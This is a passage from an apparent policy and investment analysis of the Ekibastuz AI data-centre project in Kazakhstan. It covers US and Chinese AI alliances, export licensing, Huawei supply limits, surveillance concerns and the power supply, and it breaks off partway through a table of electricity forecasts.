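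Even so, Kazakhstan's economic relationship with the United States is small. Trade between the two countries was worth $4.2 billion in 2024, according to OSW, a Polish research centre, while Kazakhstan's trade with the European Union was worth $48.7 billion. Days after the summit, President Tokayev signed a declaration in Moscow that raised relations with Russia to a "Comprehensive Strategic Partnership and Alliance".

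On 25 June 2026, ten days after the Firebird agreements, AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev was in Washington to sign Kazakhstan's accession to Pax Silica and a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains that depend less on China. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official responsible for Pax Silica, welcomed Kazakhstan for its critical minerals and its place on the trade route across the Caspian.

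Three weeks later, on 16 July, Kazakhstan and 28 other governments, including Uzbekistan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed and which will be based in Shanghai. The next day Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, opened his speech in Mandarin and spoke before two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* points out that diplomats settle such arrangements in advance. Kazakhstan was therefore probably preparing for Shanghai when it signed in Washington. In October it was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO.

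### What membership of Pax Silica gives

Membership in Pax Silica gives Kazakhstan no legal right to chips. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the initiative as a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy. In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment found no licensing requirements attached to the initiative.

Signing Pax Silica does not by itself exempt a country from US licence requirements for advanced chips. Singapore had already signed when a BIS rule of November 2026 added it to the countries where these chips need a licence. Qatar is also a signatory and still needs licences, while Finland generally doesn't. Kazakhstan remains in Country Group D:1 after joining. Membership may help a licence application indirectly, because BIS considers foreign policy and consults the State Department, which runs Pax Silica.

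Members of Pax Silica can take part in shared AI investment projects, and the US government offers them what the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* calls "concierge" services for buying American AI products. The AI Opportunity Partnership covers regulation, research, minerals, energy and private investment in data centres. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), it also mentions access to computing resources and trusted AI models, but that account gives no number of chips, sum of money or delivery date.

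The US Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program, a separate scheme, has firmer conditions. It helps groups of companies sell complete AI packages abroad, from chips to applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value must be American, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). Companies from China, or under Chinese control, can't join these groups or help carry out the work, and the package can't include Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. GPPi finds that other non-US companies can join if they have no links to countries of concern, although the Atlantic Council thought non-US companies would be ineligible. Kazakhtelecom could therefore be a partner, but it would have to keep its Chinese contractors out of the package.

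### The draft letter and the replies

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partner countries to choose between the American and Chinese initiatives. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a June declaration of shared aims that has more signatories than Pax Silica. Officials wrote in the draft that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones (Taipei Times, 2026).

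The Jerusalem Post reports that the draft was undated and that Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send it or whether officials might still change it. The draft did not name China, define a conflicting commitment, set a deadline or specify a penalty. According to a Tech Times analysis in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026), the US would have to enforce the demand through its control of AI chips, since they need regular replacement.

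Expulsion from Pax Silica would not by itself cancel Firebird's licence, because the two have different legal bases. The next licence is more likely to be at risk. The department that drafted the letter also reviews chip applications, so it could object to an application or ask for conditions without sending the letter. Firebird could need another licence well before any chips wear out, because its known licence covers only 45,000 of the 100,000 GPUs planned for the Valley.

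Kazakhstan can push back because the United States also needs its uranium. The country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). If the US government expelled Kazakhstan, it would weaken the supply chains that Pax Silica is supposed to strengthen. But Kazakhstan would lose a customer if it cut off American reactors, so it can use this leverage more easily in negotiations than in an open dispute.

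Kazakh officials did not reply in public. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to develop a scientific AI platform together. The two countries are also building AI models for managing water, and Kazakh space engineers have trained in China to analyse satellite data with AI. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) interprets these contacts as a sign that Astana intends to keep working with China. But academies usually take longer than four days to negotiate such agreements, so this one is better evidence of an existing policy than of a reply to Washington.

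Uzbekistan responded more directly when Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to President Mirziyoyev, said on 24 August that the country wanted access to American chips and models as well as cheaper Chinese open-source models. The limit in the remote access rule doesn't apply when an Uzbek company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on licensed American chips, because this doesn't give the Chinese developer access to the chips. But the company would have to either keep the project outside the American AI Exports Program or use other models for it.

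Rubio took a softer line than the draft when he met the five foreign ministers in Samarkand on 19 October. The Straits Times' *Rubio seeks to expand Central Asia ties with pomp-filled Uzbekistan visit* quotes him as saying, "Countries want to have as many relationships as possible." Zerkalo.az's *В Самарканде проходит Министерская встреча «С5+1»* reports that he also said the United States was not asking governments in the region to stop working with anyone else. Since Rubio heads the department that drafted the letter, an ultimatum seems less likely than it did in August. But he was speaking about trade and investment in general, and a country could remain free to trade with China and still lose access to the newest chips.

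### What China supplies

Kazakhstan depends on the United States for its most advanced computing. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, its two main Kazakh-language models build on weights from the American company Meta, and Google Cloud has agreed to run a node in Astana. China is more important in the networks and equipment around the chips.

Abdykamit's *Kazakhstan’s First 50 MW Data Center to Launch in June 2027* lists several agreements with Chinese companies. The AI ministry has one with Huawei, and the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna plans to buy Huawei equipment. Transtelecom and GuoDong Group plan to build mobile telecoms towers. Kazakhtelecom will work with Hengtong Group, a cable manufacturer, on Data Center Valley itself.

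The Hengtong agreement deserves the most attention from Firebird's customers. BIS put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019 and added several Hengtong companies in 2021. The list restricts what Americans can supply to those companies, but it does not generally stop a Kazakh company from buying their products. A power cable is a much smaller security concern than a switch that carries customers' data, but Kazakhtelecom has not specified what Hengtong will supply, and a tenant can't assess the risk until it does.

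Huawei's AI chips would pose a greater risk to a site than its phone masts. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate US export controls. An operator that installed Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's would make its next export licence harder to obtain, even if a different customer used the Ascend chips. The safest arrangement is to keep Chinese equipment in separate buildings and on separate networks, and to give American suppliers a complete list of the equipment connected to the halls that house their chips.

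China may also limit what it supplies. By August it was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading AI models, and on 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

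The location of the model would therefore matter to a host. A Kazakh bank could send questions to a restricted model running in China, but the model's developer might need Chinese permission to install it at Ekibastuz. If the developer also wanted more than 222 of Nvidia's B300 chips there, the operator would need a separate US licence. An operator that relies on renting to Chinese AI companies would then depend on approval from two rival governments. A local company using published Chinese models would be largely unaffected. The Chinese list is still a draft, but ChinaTalk reports that exports of the listed technologies must be registered in advance until a final version takes effect.

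### What Russia can affect

Russia supplies little of the advanced technology at Ekibastuz, but it can affect the site in several ways. Most of Kazakhstan's international internet traffic crosses Russian territory. The northern power grid, which serves Ekibastuz, is synchronized with Russia's, and Kazakhstan imports Russian electricity when it runs short. Both countries also belong to a customs union, the Eurasian Economic Union, which is likely to worry American officials assessing the risk of diversion.

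Kazakhstan's greatest economic dependence is on a pipeline. *Continental Asia and the Rise of Portfolio Politics* (Murtazashvili, 2026) reports that oil makes up about half of the country's exports and that the Caspian Pipeline Consortium, whose line runs through Russia to the Black Sea, carries 80% of its crude. Roughly 40% of export earnings therefore depend on this one route. A long closure would leave the government with less money for power lines and other infrastructure, and could make Kazakhtelecom's promised $1 billion harder to finance, though it would not switch off a cluster. Kazakhstan's foreign minister and Rubio discussed the pipeline in July, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's Foreign Minister and U.S. Secretary of State Hold Telephone Conversation* (2026).

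Chips can reach Ekibastuz without crossing Russia. Cargo on the Middle Corridor, a rail and shipping route through the Caucasus and across the Caspian, grew from 0.8 million to 4.5 million tonnes in seven years, according to Steptoe's *Central Asia's Growing Role In US Critical Minerals Strategy* (2026). The racks for 45,000 chips would weigh under 1,000 tonnes in total, and Firebird could also fly them in.

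Russia has little obvious reason to single out a data centre that would buy power from Kazakh coal plants and employ few people. The site is more likely to suffer from a wider dispute over sanctions, oil or the war in Ukraine. Russian influence in the region has also weakened since 2022, and China is now the main trading partner of all five Central Asian countries, according to Daily Sabah's *US seeks stronger Central Asia ties, greater business access*.

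### The bargain between the United States and the UAE

The UAE is the best-known example of a country that gave up some Chinese technology to get American chips. The Emirati AI company G42 removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and an agreement on AI cooperation.

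The UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to bring its security rules closer to US ones to prevent chips from being diverted. In return, the United States offered access to advanced chips. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary deal would allow up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

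The chips took longer than the announcement suggested:

| Time after the May 2025 agreement | What the US government did |
| --- | --- |
| 4 months | Licensed Microsoft's shipments |
| 5 months | Had licensed several billion dollars of chips for other American customers |
| 6 months | Let G42 buy up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent |
| 14 months | Moved the UAE to a more favourable Country Group and exempted approved companies |

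G42's first approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the reported plan. American companies got approval earlier, probably because US officials already knew how to hold them accountable.

The process looks faster in Kazakhstan, where Firebird disclosed its licence 44 days after the country joined Pax Silica. But Firebird is American and already had two licences for Armenia, and its application may have been under review before the signing. Kazakhstan also gave much less than the UAE. It can't match the UAE's investment in the United States, and it hasn't published a promise to remove Chinese equipment. Keeping that equipment out now would cost Kazakhtelecom much less than replacing it in a working data centre if BIS later asks for such a promise.

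### Prudent diversification or an unstable double membership

Murtazashvili, a political scientist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Kazakhstan is right to have many partners. She describes its policy as a portfolio in which Russia carries its oil, China helped to build its railways and the United States is investing in its tungsten. Because each relationship covers a different sector, Kazakhstan can deepen one without abandoning another.

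Her strongest evidence comes from January 2022, when unrest threatened Tokayev's government and he called in troops from a Russian-led military alliance. Five months later, sitting beside Vladimir Putin, he refused to recognise the separatist territories in eastern Ukraine, although many observers had expected him to follow Moscow's wishes after the intervention. She says Kazakhstan has also complied with Western sanctions on Russia.

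The Belfer Center is less confident that this can continue in technology. It finds that Kazakhstan can work with both China and the United States at this early stage, but may no longer be able to if the two countries keep separating their technology industries. The draft letter is the clearest sign so far of how this could happen.

The disagreement depends mostly on whether AI can be divided into separate jobs. Tungsten and oil pipelines have little to do with each other, but Nvidia's chips and Hengtong's cables may end up on the same campus. Murtazashvili was also writing in May, before Kazakhstan had joined either initiative. Her argument is stronger if China's role is limited to mobile towers, water management and published models than if Chinese companies supply the networks that connect American chips.

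Much of the risk also depends on what WAICO becomes. The Times of Central Asia argues that the important question is what Kazakhstan has agreed to do there and whether this conflicts with particular Pax Silica projects. Membership would be easy to combine with US licences if WAICO only held conferences and trained specialists, but hard if it required members to share computing capacity or adopt Chinese security standards.

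In an alliance with the US, American policy may be the less stable side. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), experts said the US government had an erratic export control strategy and was deciding on access to advanced models as it went along. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer questions whether countries should bet on Trump policies that may not last. A government that cut its ties with China to please the Trump administration might get little credit from the next one.

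Kazakhstan's policy therefore makes more sense for the country than for a single data centre. If relations with Washington deteriorated, the country could still sell oil, borrow from China and import Chinese computers, but Firebird would have a building designed around Nvidia chips and no equivalent supplier. An investor in that building can't rely on Kazakhstan's other trade and borrowing to cover the loss, and should insist on contractual protection, such as the right to stop paying if an export licence is refused or revoked.

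### When to reassess the risk

Tokayev is due to attend the G20 summit in the United States in December 2026. A meeting there with Trump could clarify whether Washington still objects to Kazakhstan's membership of WAICO. WAICO's first meeting, which Tokayev has offered to host in Astana, should make it clearer what members must do.

Any of the following would justify a new assessment:

| Event | Why it matters | What to do |
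| --- | --- | --- |
| The State Department sends the letter with a deadline or a penalty | The next licence could depend on Kazakhstan leaving WAICO | Delay spending on facilities for unlicensed chips |
| WAICO members accept duties on data, standards or shared computing | These could conflict with licence conditions | Compare the text with the licence before Kazakhstan ratifies it |
| Huawei or Hengtong equipment goes into networks that serve the American chips | BIS or American customers may object | Ask for an equipment list and separate the networks |
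| China adopts its export controls | Chinese tenants may need permission to install their models | Check where each tenant's model will run |
| BIS delays or refuses Firebird's next licence | Expansion would stop, and replacements might follow | Recalculate revenue for 45,000 chips |
| US prosecutors find AI chips diverted through Kazakhstan | Even honest operators could face stricter conditions | Repeat the inventory and customer checks |
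| Oil exports through Russia stop for months | The government and Kazakhtelecom may run short of money | Review who will pay for unfinished infrastructure |

A licensing officer can respond to these events gradually, for example by approving 10,000 chips at a time or requiring Chinese equipment to stay outside the halls. An investor has fewer options once the building is up, so it should agree with Firebird and Kazakhtelecom beforehand on which events will pause construction and who will bear the cost.

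## Whether exporting countries gain from clusters abroad

The US government has taken conflicting positions on clusters abroad. In August 2026 the State Department was trying to assemble a group of American companies to build data centres in Egypt. In November President Trump threatened to tax companies that build AI data centres in other countries. By then BIS had licensed 45,000 chips for Kazakhstan. The officials who decide on the next licence for Ekibastuz will have heard arguments from both sides, some much stronger than others.

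### The case for approval

US officials want to avoid repeating what happened in telecoms, where China became dominant, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for exporting complete American AI systems to willing partners and warned that countries the United States didn't supply would turn to its rivals.

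Supporters also expect early customers to stay. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a customer leaving an American cloud for Huawei would have to move its data, retrain its staff and rebuild its applications. Harithas worries less about countries openly defying Washington than about them slowly moving away from it. Countries that Washington deliberately keeps a generation behind may build a modest AI industry of their own, using open models that often come from China.

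Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, attacked the AI Diffusion Rule in a series of blog posts and warned that it would hand the market to Chinese competitors. Oracle had a commercial stake in the rule, since it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the limit for a single country.

Power is another reason to build abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who met President Tokayev in October 2026, suggested at a forum with Kazakhstan's AI minister that the country use its energy for data centres, UA.News reports. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips for such projects. Harithas, who has no chips to sell, also considers it impractical to keep all new AI infrastructure in the United States while demand grows so quickly.

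Finally, supporters argue that a licence gives the United States a continuing say in what happens at the site. If the host buys elsewhere, Washington has no licence conditions to enforce.

### The case for strict limits

The main argument for limits is that the American lead in AI depends on chips. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and trails badly only in hardware. McGuire worked on technology at the White House's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. On this view, letting Chinese companies rent a cluster abroad gives them the one major resource they lack.

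Chinese companies do want to rent advanced chips. Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300s after the November 2026 rule on remote access, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. At $3.40 per chip per hour, the average price implied by the revenue forecast for Ekibastuz, $150 million would pay for about 5,000 chips for a year. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

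Supporters of limits also worry that the host gains bargaining power over the companies that depend on its site, and that chips and model weights are harder to protect abroad. They fear that American users may have to wait for chips sent elsewhere, and that an authoritarian government may use the computing power against its own people.

Few of these critics want to ban third-country clusters. McGuire objected to sales to China, and Moolenaar praised a rule about renting. On ChinaTalk in January 2025, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, worried about dictators building supercomputers in the Kazakh desert without the United States knowing, but he proposed tracking where the chips are. Trump's threatened tax comes closest to outright opposition.

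### Whether China could supply the chips instead

If the United States refused Kazakhstan, Huawei would be the obvious alternative, but it could not fill an order of this size without taking chips from its Chinese customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. If Firebird's 45,000 licensed chips are B300s, they equal about 153,000 H100s, so replacing them would take more than a sixth of Huawei's estimated 2026 output.

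Huawei has ruled out exports on that scale for now. "We do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China," its rotating chairman Eric Xu said in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. He said Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

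Huawei's chips compare better for inference. A chip generating an answer has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The 950DT's memory is half as fast as the B300's, and Epoch AI assumes the chip also costs half as much, about $20,000. Measured by memory speed, 90,000 Ascends could replace Firebird's 45,000 chips for the same $1.8 billion. But this would take more than a quarter of the year's 950DTs, and Huawei recently raised the price by 60%. Tom's Hardware also expects Huawei's large systems to do far less work per watt than Nvidia's, a serious drawback in a country that runs short of electricity.

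Huawei can still compete for small government projects. In August it bid to build a training cluster and two inference clusters for Egypt within 12 months, using 2,008 chips. The State Department responded by trying to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). If all the chips were Ascend 950s, they would equal about 300 B300s, or four of the 625 racks licensed for Ekibastuz. Huawei can spare that many, and a first large foreign customer would be good advertising.

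The best evidence that exporting countries may lose markets comes from Malaysia. In September, its government was leaning towards Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips for a $494 million project to gain more control over national data. The Business Times reports that this would be the first known case of a foreign government officially choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. US officials had warned against using the 910C.

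But most Malaysian buyers could still get Nvidia chips without a licence at the time, so Malaysia was not reacting to a refusal. The case shows that some governments want a second supplier even when the first is available. The licence requirement that BIS imposed on Malaysia two months later may strengthen that wish.

McGuire adds that American policy towards China affects how many chips China can export. While Chinese companies are short of chips at home, Beijing has little reason to send any abroad. BIS approved the sale of nearly 879,000 older American chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If Nvidia and AMD delivered them all, China would gain about as much computing power as Huawei produces in 2026, and could spare more Ascends for export. Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) cites BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that few had arrived by July. Full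 delivery would probably increase Huawei's exports more than refusing to sell American chips to Kazakhstan would.

This could change within the life of the Ekibastuz site. Alibaba and Tencent expect Chinese companies to make advanced AI chips at scale in 2027 or 2028, according to Head Topics' *US Approves Nvidia and AMD GPU Sales to Chinese Military-Linked Entities*. Epoch AI is more doubtful because China makes too little high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. But in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s, enough for roughly 80 to 120 clusters the size of Firebird's. Chinese customers would take most of these chips, but Kazakhstan might still have a real alternative when Firebird's first chips need replacing in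 the early 2030s.

### Whether a cluster abroad adds computing power or moves it

If BIS revoked Firebird's licence, Nvidia would sell the 45,000 chips to someone else. Supply is roughly fixed in the short run. Memory is so scarce that Nvidia is cutting the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip, according to Epoch AI, and McGuire finds that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. So a chip that goes to Ekibastuz in 2027 is probably one that another customer wanted.

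Sending chips abroad adds computing capacity only if the host can switch them on sooner than the customer who would otherwise have received them. If the 45,000 chips would otherwise wait nine months for a grid connection in the United States, installing them at once in a finished hall abroad would add about 34,000 chip-years of computing. If an American hall with power is ready, sending them abroad adds nothing. If they go to Kazakhstan instead of that American hall and the building there is nine months late, the world loses the same 34,000 chip-years. The argument that clusters abroad add capacity therefore depends on the host's construction schedule.

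This one project has little effect on American users, since 45,000 chips are less than 1% of the number Nvidia will make in 2026. The plan to send the UAE up to 500,000 chips a year would affect them more, because that would be about 8% of current output.

Refusing a licence also doesn't ensure that the chips stay in the exporting country. Harithas identified Australia, with about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, as the leading candidate to gain from the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on Malaysia. Chips installed abroad may also serve the exporting country's own companies. If American companies used 80% of the capacity at Ekibastuz, the share reported for Armenia, 9,000 of the 45,000 chips would be left for everyone else.

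### How much influence survives installation

Once the chips are in Kazakhstan, the United States can still withhold new ones, and the operator needs permission to rent large amounts of computing to restricted customers. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion. Those penalties could hurt a whole economy, so Washington would probably hesitate to use them against Kazakhstan, which supplies uranium to American reactors.

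Withholding new chips would put a host at a disadvantage only gradually. Harithas cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. A host that broke with Washington would keep its cluster, but at that rate the same number of new chips would be more than four times as powerful after four years. A commercial operator competing for customers can't accept that gap, but a government that needs only enough computing to monitor its citizens can. American influence is therefore strongest over hosts that want to stay in the AI business and weakest over those likely to cause the most harm.

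The record so far is mixed. The Emirati company G42 removed Huawei equipment to get American chips, but it did so before the chips arrived, when Washington's bargaining position was strongest. Malaysia already had large American-equipped sites when it began to favour Huawei for its own project. Yet in November its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which US officials would surely welcome. Neither country has openly defied a licence condition after delivery, so nobody knows how the United States would respond if one did.

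The host gains influence too. Kazakhstan's government could threaten to raise taxes or cut power at Ekibastuz. That threat would be serious for any company that ran much of its service there, but it would barely affect the American AI industry as a whole. A US official worried about the host's bargaining power should consider how much each important tenant depends on the site, as well as the total number of chips.

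### Whether small inference sites carry the same risks

Some of the risks grow with the site and others hardly do.

| Concern | Effect of the site's size |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese or Russian companies renting computing | Grows with the number of chips they can get |
| Training a powerful model | Needs thousands of chips working together |
| Host's bargaining power | Grows with tenants' dependence on the site |
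| Theft of model weights | Depends mostly on which models the site runs |
| Surveillance by the host | A few hundred chips may be enough |

The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations is a useful marker of a powerful model. A restricted customer may now rent just under 758 H100s without a licence. If training uses 40% of the chips' peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the threshold. Firebird's 45,000 chips, each at least twice as fast as an H100, would need about a month. The Ekibastuz cluster would have only about 14% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, so it is unlikely to be used to train the best models, but it could train capable ones.

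Even a small site can expose a model to theft, because a company has to copy the whole model to any site that runs it. A single rack of 72 chips can hold the weights of a very large model. A few racks running an American company's most valuable model in a poorly guarded building would be a greater theft risk than thousands of chips running models that anyone can download. BIS no longer controls the export of weights, so the licensing officer would have to address this risk through conditions on the chips or leave it to the model's owner.

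An official who approves small inference sites automatically would thus reduce the risks from renting and training, but not those from theft and surveillance.

### Human rights

The Egyptian project shows how little computing a surveillance system needs. Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company under US sanctions, bid jointly for data centres with military and surveillance uses. They proposed using Egypt's population database to recognise people and vehicles, and monitoring events in cities, according to 최, in *중화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*. Their presentation included the emblem of China's Ministry of Public Security. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that iFlytek was helping the Chinese authorities develop a system to identify targeted voices in phone conversations.

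Supporters of approval can fairly reply that if Washington refused, Egypt would be left with Huawei. But an American bid would change only the supplier unless its terms barred the surveillance. A human rights group has good reason to oppose both bids if either would give the same police force the same system.

At Ekibastuz, the objection applies mainly to any chips the Kazakh state can use. The authorities shut down the internet nationwide during the January 2022 unrest, so it is reasonable to ask what they would do with more computing power in another crisis. Capacity that European or American companies rent is a smaller concern, although the income still helps the government.

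BIS could prohibit the police and intelligence services from using the licensed chips as a condition of the license. This would be hard to enforce, because an operator can refuse a suspicious foreign customer much more easily than it can refuse the host country's interior ministry. Inspectors would need access to usage records as well as to the racks, and a Kazakh law that let the security services demand secret access would make the condition nearly worthless. The condition also would not cover the several hundred Nvidia chips that Kazakhtelecom already runs in Astana and Almaty, which may be enough for surveillance.

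### Caps, ownership rules and a required share at home

Exporting countries could set various limits on exports instead of approving or refusing everything. The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect, but its numbers give a good idea of how such limits would work at Ekibastuz.

The rule capped most countries at the equivalent of 49,901 H100s in total through 2027. Harithas converts this to about 13,200 GB300s, less than a third of the 45,000 in Firebird's licence for Kazakhstan. Approved local companies could have had up to about 84,400 GB300s by the end of 2027, enough to cover Firebird's licence but not the 100,000 GPUs that Kazakh officials have promised.

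A cap limits how much any one host can divert or use as leverage, but it applies equally to careful and careless hosts. A fixed cap also allows fewer chips as they become more powerful. Harithas calculates that the basic allowance would cover only about 6,400 of the chips current in 2027. In a country with a single large project, a national cap is in effect a decision about one company, which BIS can make better by examining that company.

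An American company with advance approval had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and its closest allies combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. To place 45,000 chips in Kazakhstan under the 7% limit, Firebird would have needed about 640,000 similar chips worldwide, at least half of them in the United States. Only the largest cloud companies could meet that condition, and it would have required little change from most of them because they already keep much of their capacity at home. The rule would have protected American users but shut out the smaller companies most willing to build in places like Ekibastuz.

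The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already favours American companies in Malaysia and the four other countries it added in November 2026, and it gave American companies the first licences for the UAE. US authorities can fine or prosecute an American owner, which they can't easily do to a foreign one.

But American ownership doesn't prevent a host country from seizing the building or Chinese customers from using it. The analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Ownership rules therefore also need a limit on renting, which has been in place since November.

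The most sensible compromise for Ekibastuz is probably American ownership, strict rules on customers, and chip licences issued in stages. Staged licences preserve influence that Washington would otherwise lose once the chips were delivered. But lenders dislike them. A bank financing a building for 45,000 chips won't accept a licence for only the first 10,000 unless BIS says in advance what the operator must do to get the rest.

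### Evidence that should change minds

The two sides disagree about facts as well as values, and some of those facts will become clearer over the next two or three years.

| What to watch | Favours approval | Favours stricter limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's exports | It delivers a cluster of tens of thousands of chips abroad | It still ships only a few thousand at a time |
| Countries refused American chips | They buy Chinese systems of similar size | They wait, or rent from American clouds |
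| Chips and power in the United States | Chips wait months for electricity | Halls with power wait for chips |
| Inspections abroad | Chips and customers match the licence | Inspectors find hidden Chinese or Russian users |
| Hosts after delivery | They accept tighter conditions | They ignore conditions and keep the chips |

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres because of the remote access rule. This gives some support to the argument that Chinese companies gained a good deal from computing abroad. It also weakens one objection to sites like Ekibastuz, because if the rule keeps Chinese companies from using them, the United States gives up less by letting the chips go there.

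## Securing enough reliable electricity

Ekibastuz can probably power the 304 megawatts of data centres due in 2027, because the site is next to one of Kazakhstan's largest power stations. Power for the full gigawatt promised for 2029 is much less certain, because it would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and Kazakhstan consumed 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours more than it generated in 2025.

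### What a cluster needs from a power system

An operator needs firm power, which is electricity it can rely on at every hour, including the coldest evening of the year, when demand is highest. This requires a power station with enough spare capacity, and lines and substations that can deliver the power.

The tighter limit at Ekibastuz is the substation, which lowers the voltage of grid electricity for the site. Kazakhtelecom's substation can handle 215 megawatts, but the first two buildings need 232 at full load, so it will be too small once the second, Firebird's, opens in the third quarter of 2027. Zakon.kz reported in November that the site would need more transformers and wider distribution networks as it grew, and that the authorities were still reviewing the plan for its outside power supply. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, so a tenant should ask whether Kazakhtelecom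 has already ordered them.

The site also needs backup power. Power problems caused 54% of large data centre outages, according to Uptime Institute research cited in *Ermenistan'daki 4 milyar dolarlık yapay zekâ yatırımı enerji altyapısına takılabilir*. In a power cut, batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Astana Times reports that the Valley will meet the Tier III standard, which means staff can take any single component out of service for maintenance without shutting down the computers.

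Full backup for a cluster this large is expensive. Firebird's 164-megawatt building would need 55 generators of 3 megawatts each. Adding one spare (N+1) would bring the total to 56, and adding a complete second set (2N) would bring it to 110. At about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, the generators would burn nearly a million litres a day to power the building. An operator can save money by giving full backup only to inference, data storage and the cooling pumps, because training tolerates interruption better.

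Finally, the grid has to tolerate the fast swings in load that training causes. Suppose the cluster's draw falls by 50 megawatts within a second. A 500-megawatt coal unit that can change its output by 3% a minute would need more than three minutes to cut its output by that much, so other plants and the grid as a whole have to absorb the change.

Nvidia has built three features into its GB300 racks to smooth out power demand. A power cap limits how fast the load rises when a job starts, stored energy evens out the swings while it runs, and the chips can burn extra power at the end so that the load falls gradually. Nvidia claims this can cut peak grid demand by up to 30%, according to Utility Dive. Santiago Grijalva, an engineer at Georgia Tech, told the publication that the solution is limited to Nvidia's high-end systems. This limit matters little for Firebird, whose licence covers such systems,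 but other tenants may bring older servers.

### Why a yearly surplus can still leave a shortage

Kazakhstan's Energy Ministry expects the country to cover its own demand from early 2027 and to have a stable surplus by 2029. The table shows the 2025 results and the ministry's forecasts. The figures come from BAQ.KZ, except those for 2029, which come from The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Energy Expansion May Not Guarantee a Lasting Surplus* (2026). The last column shows each yearly balance as a constant load.

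| Year | Generation (billion kWh) | Consumption (billion kWh) | Balance (billion kWh) | As a constant load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 123.1 | 124.6 | −1.5 | −170 MW |
| 2026 | 126.5 | 127.9 | −1.4 | −160 MW |
| 2027 | 134.1 | 132.8 | +1.3 | +150 MW |
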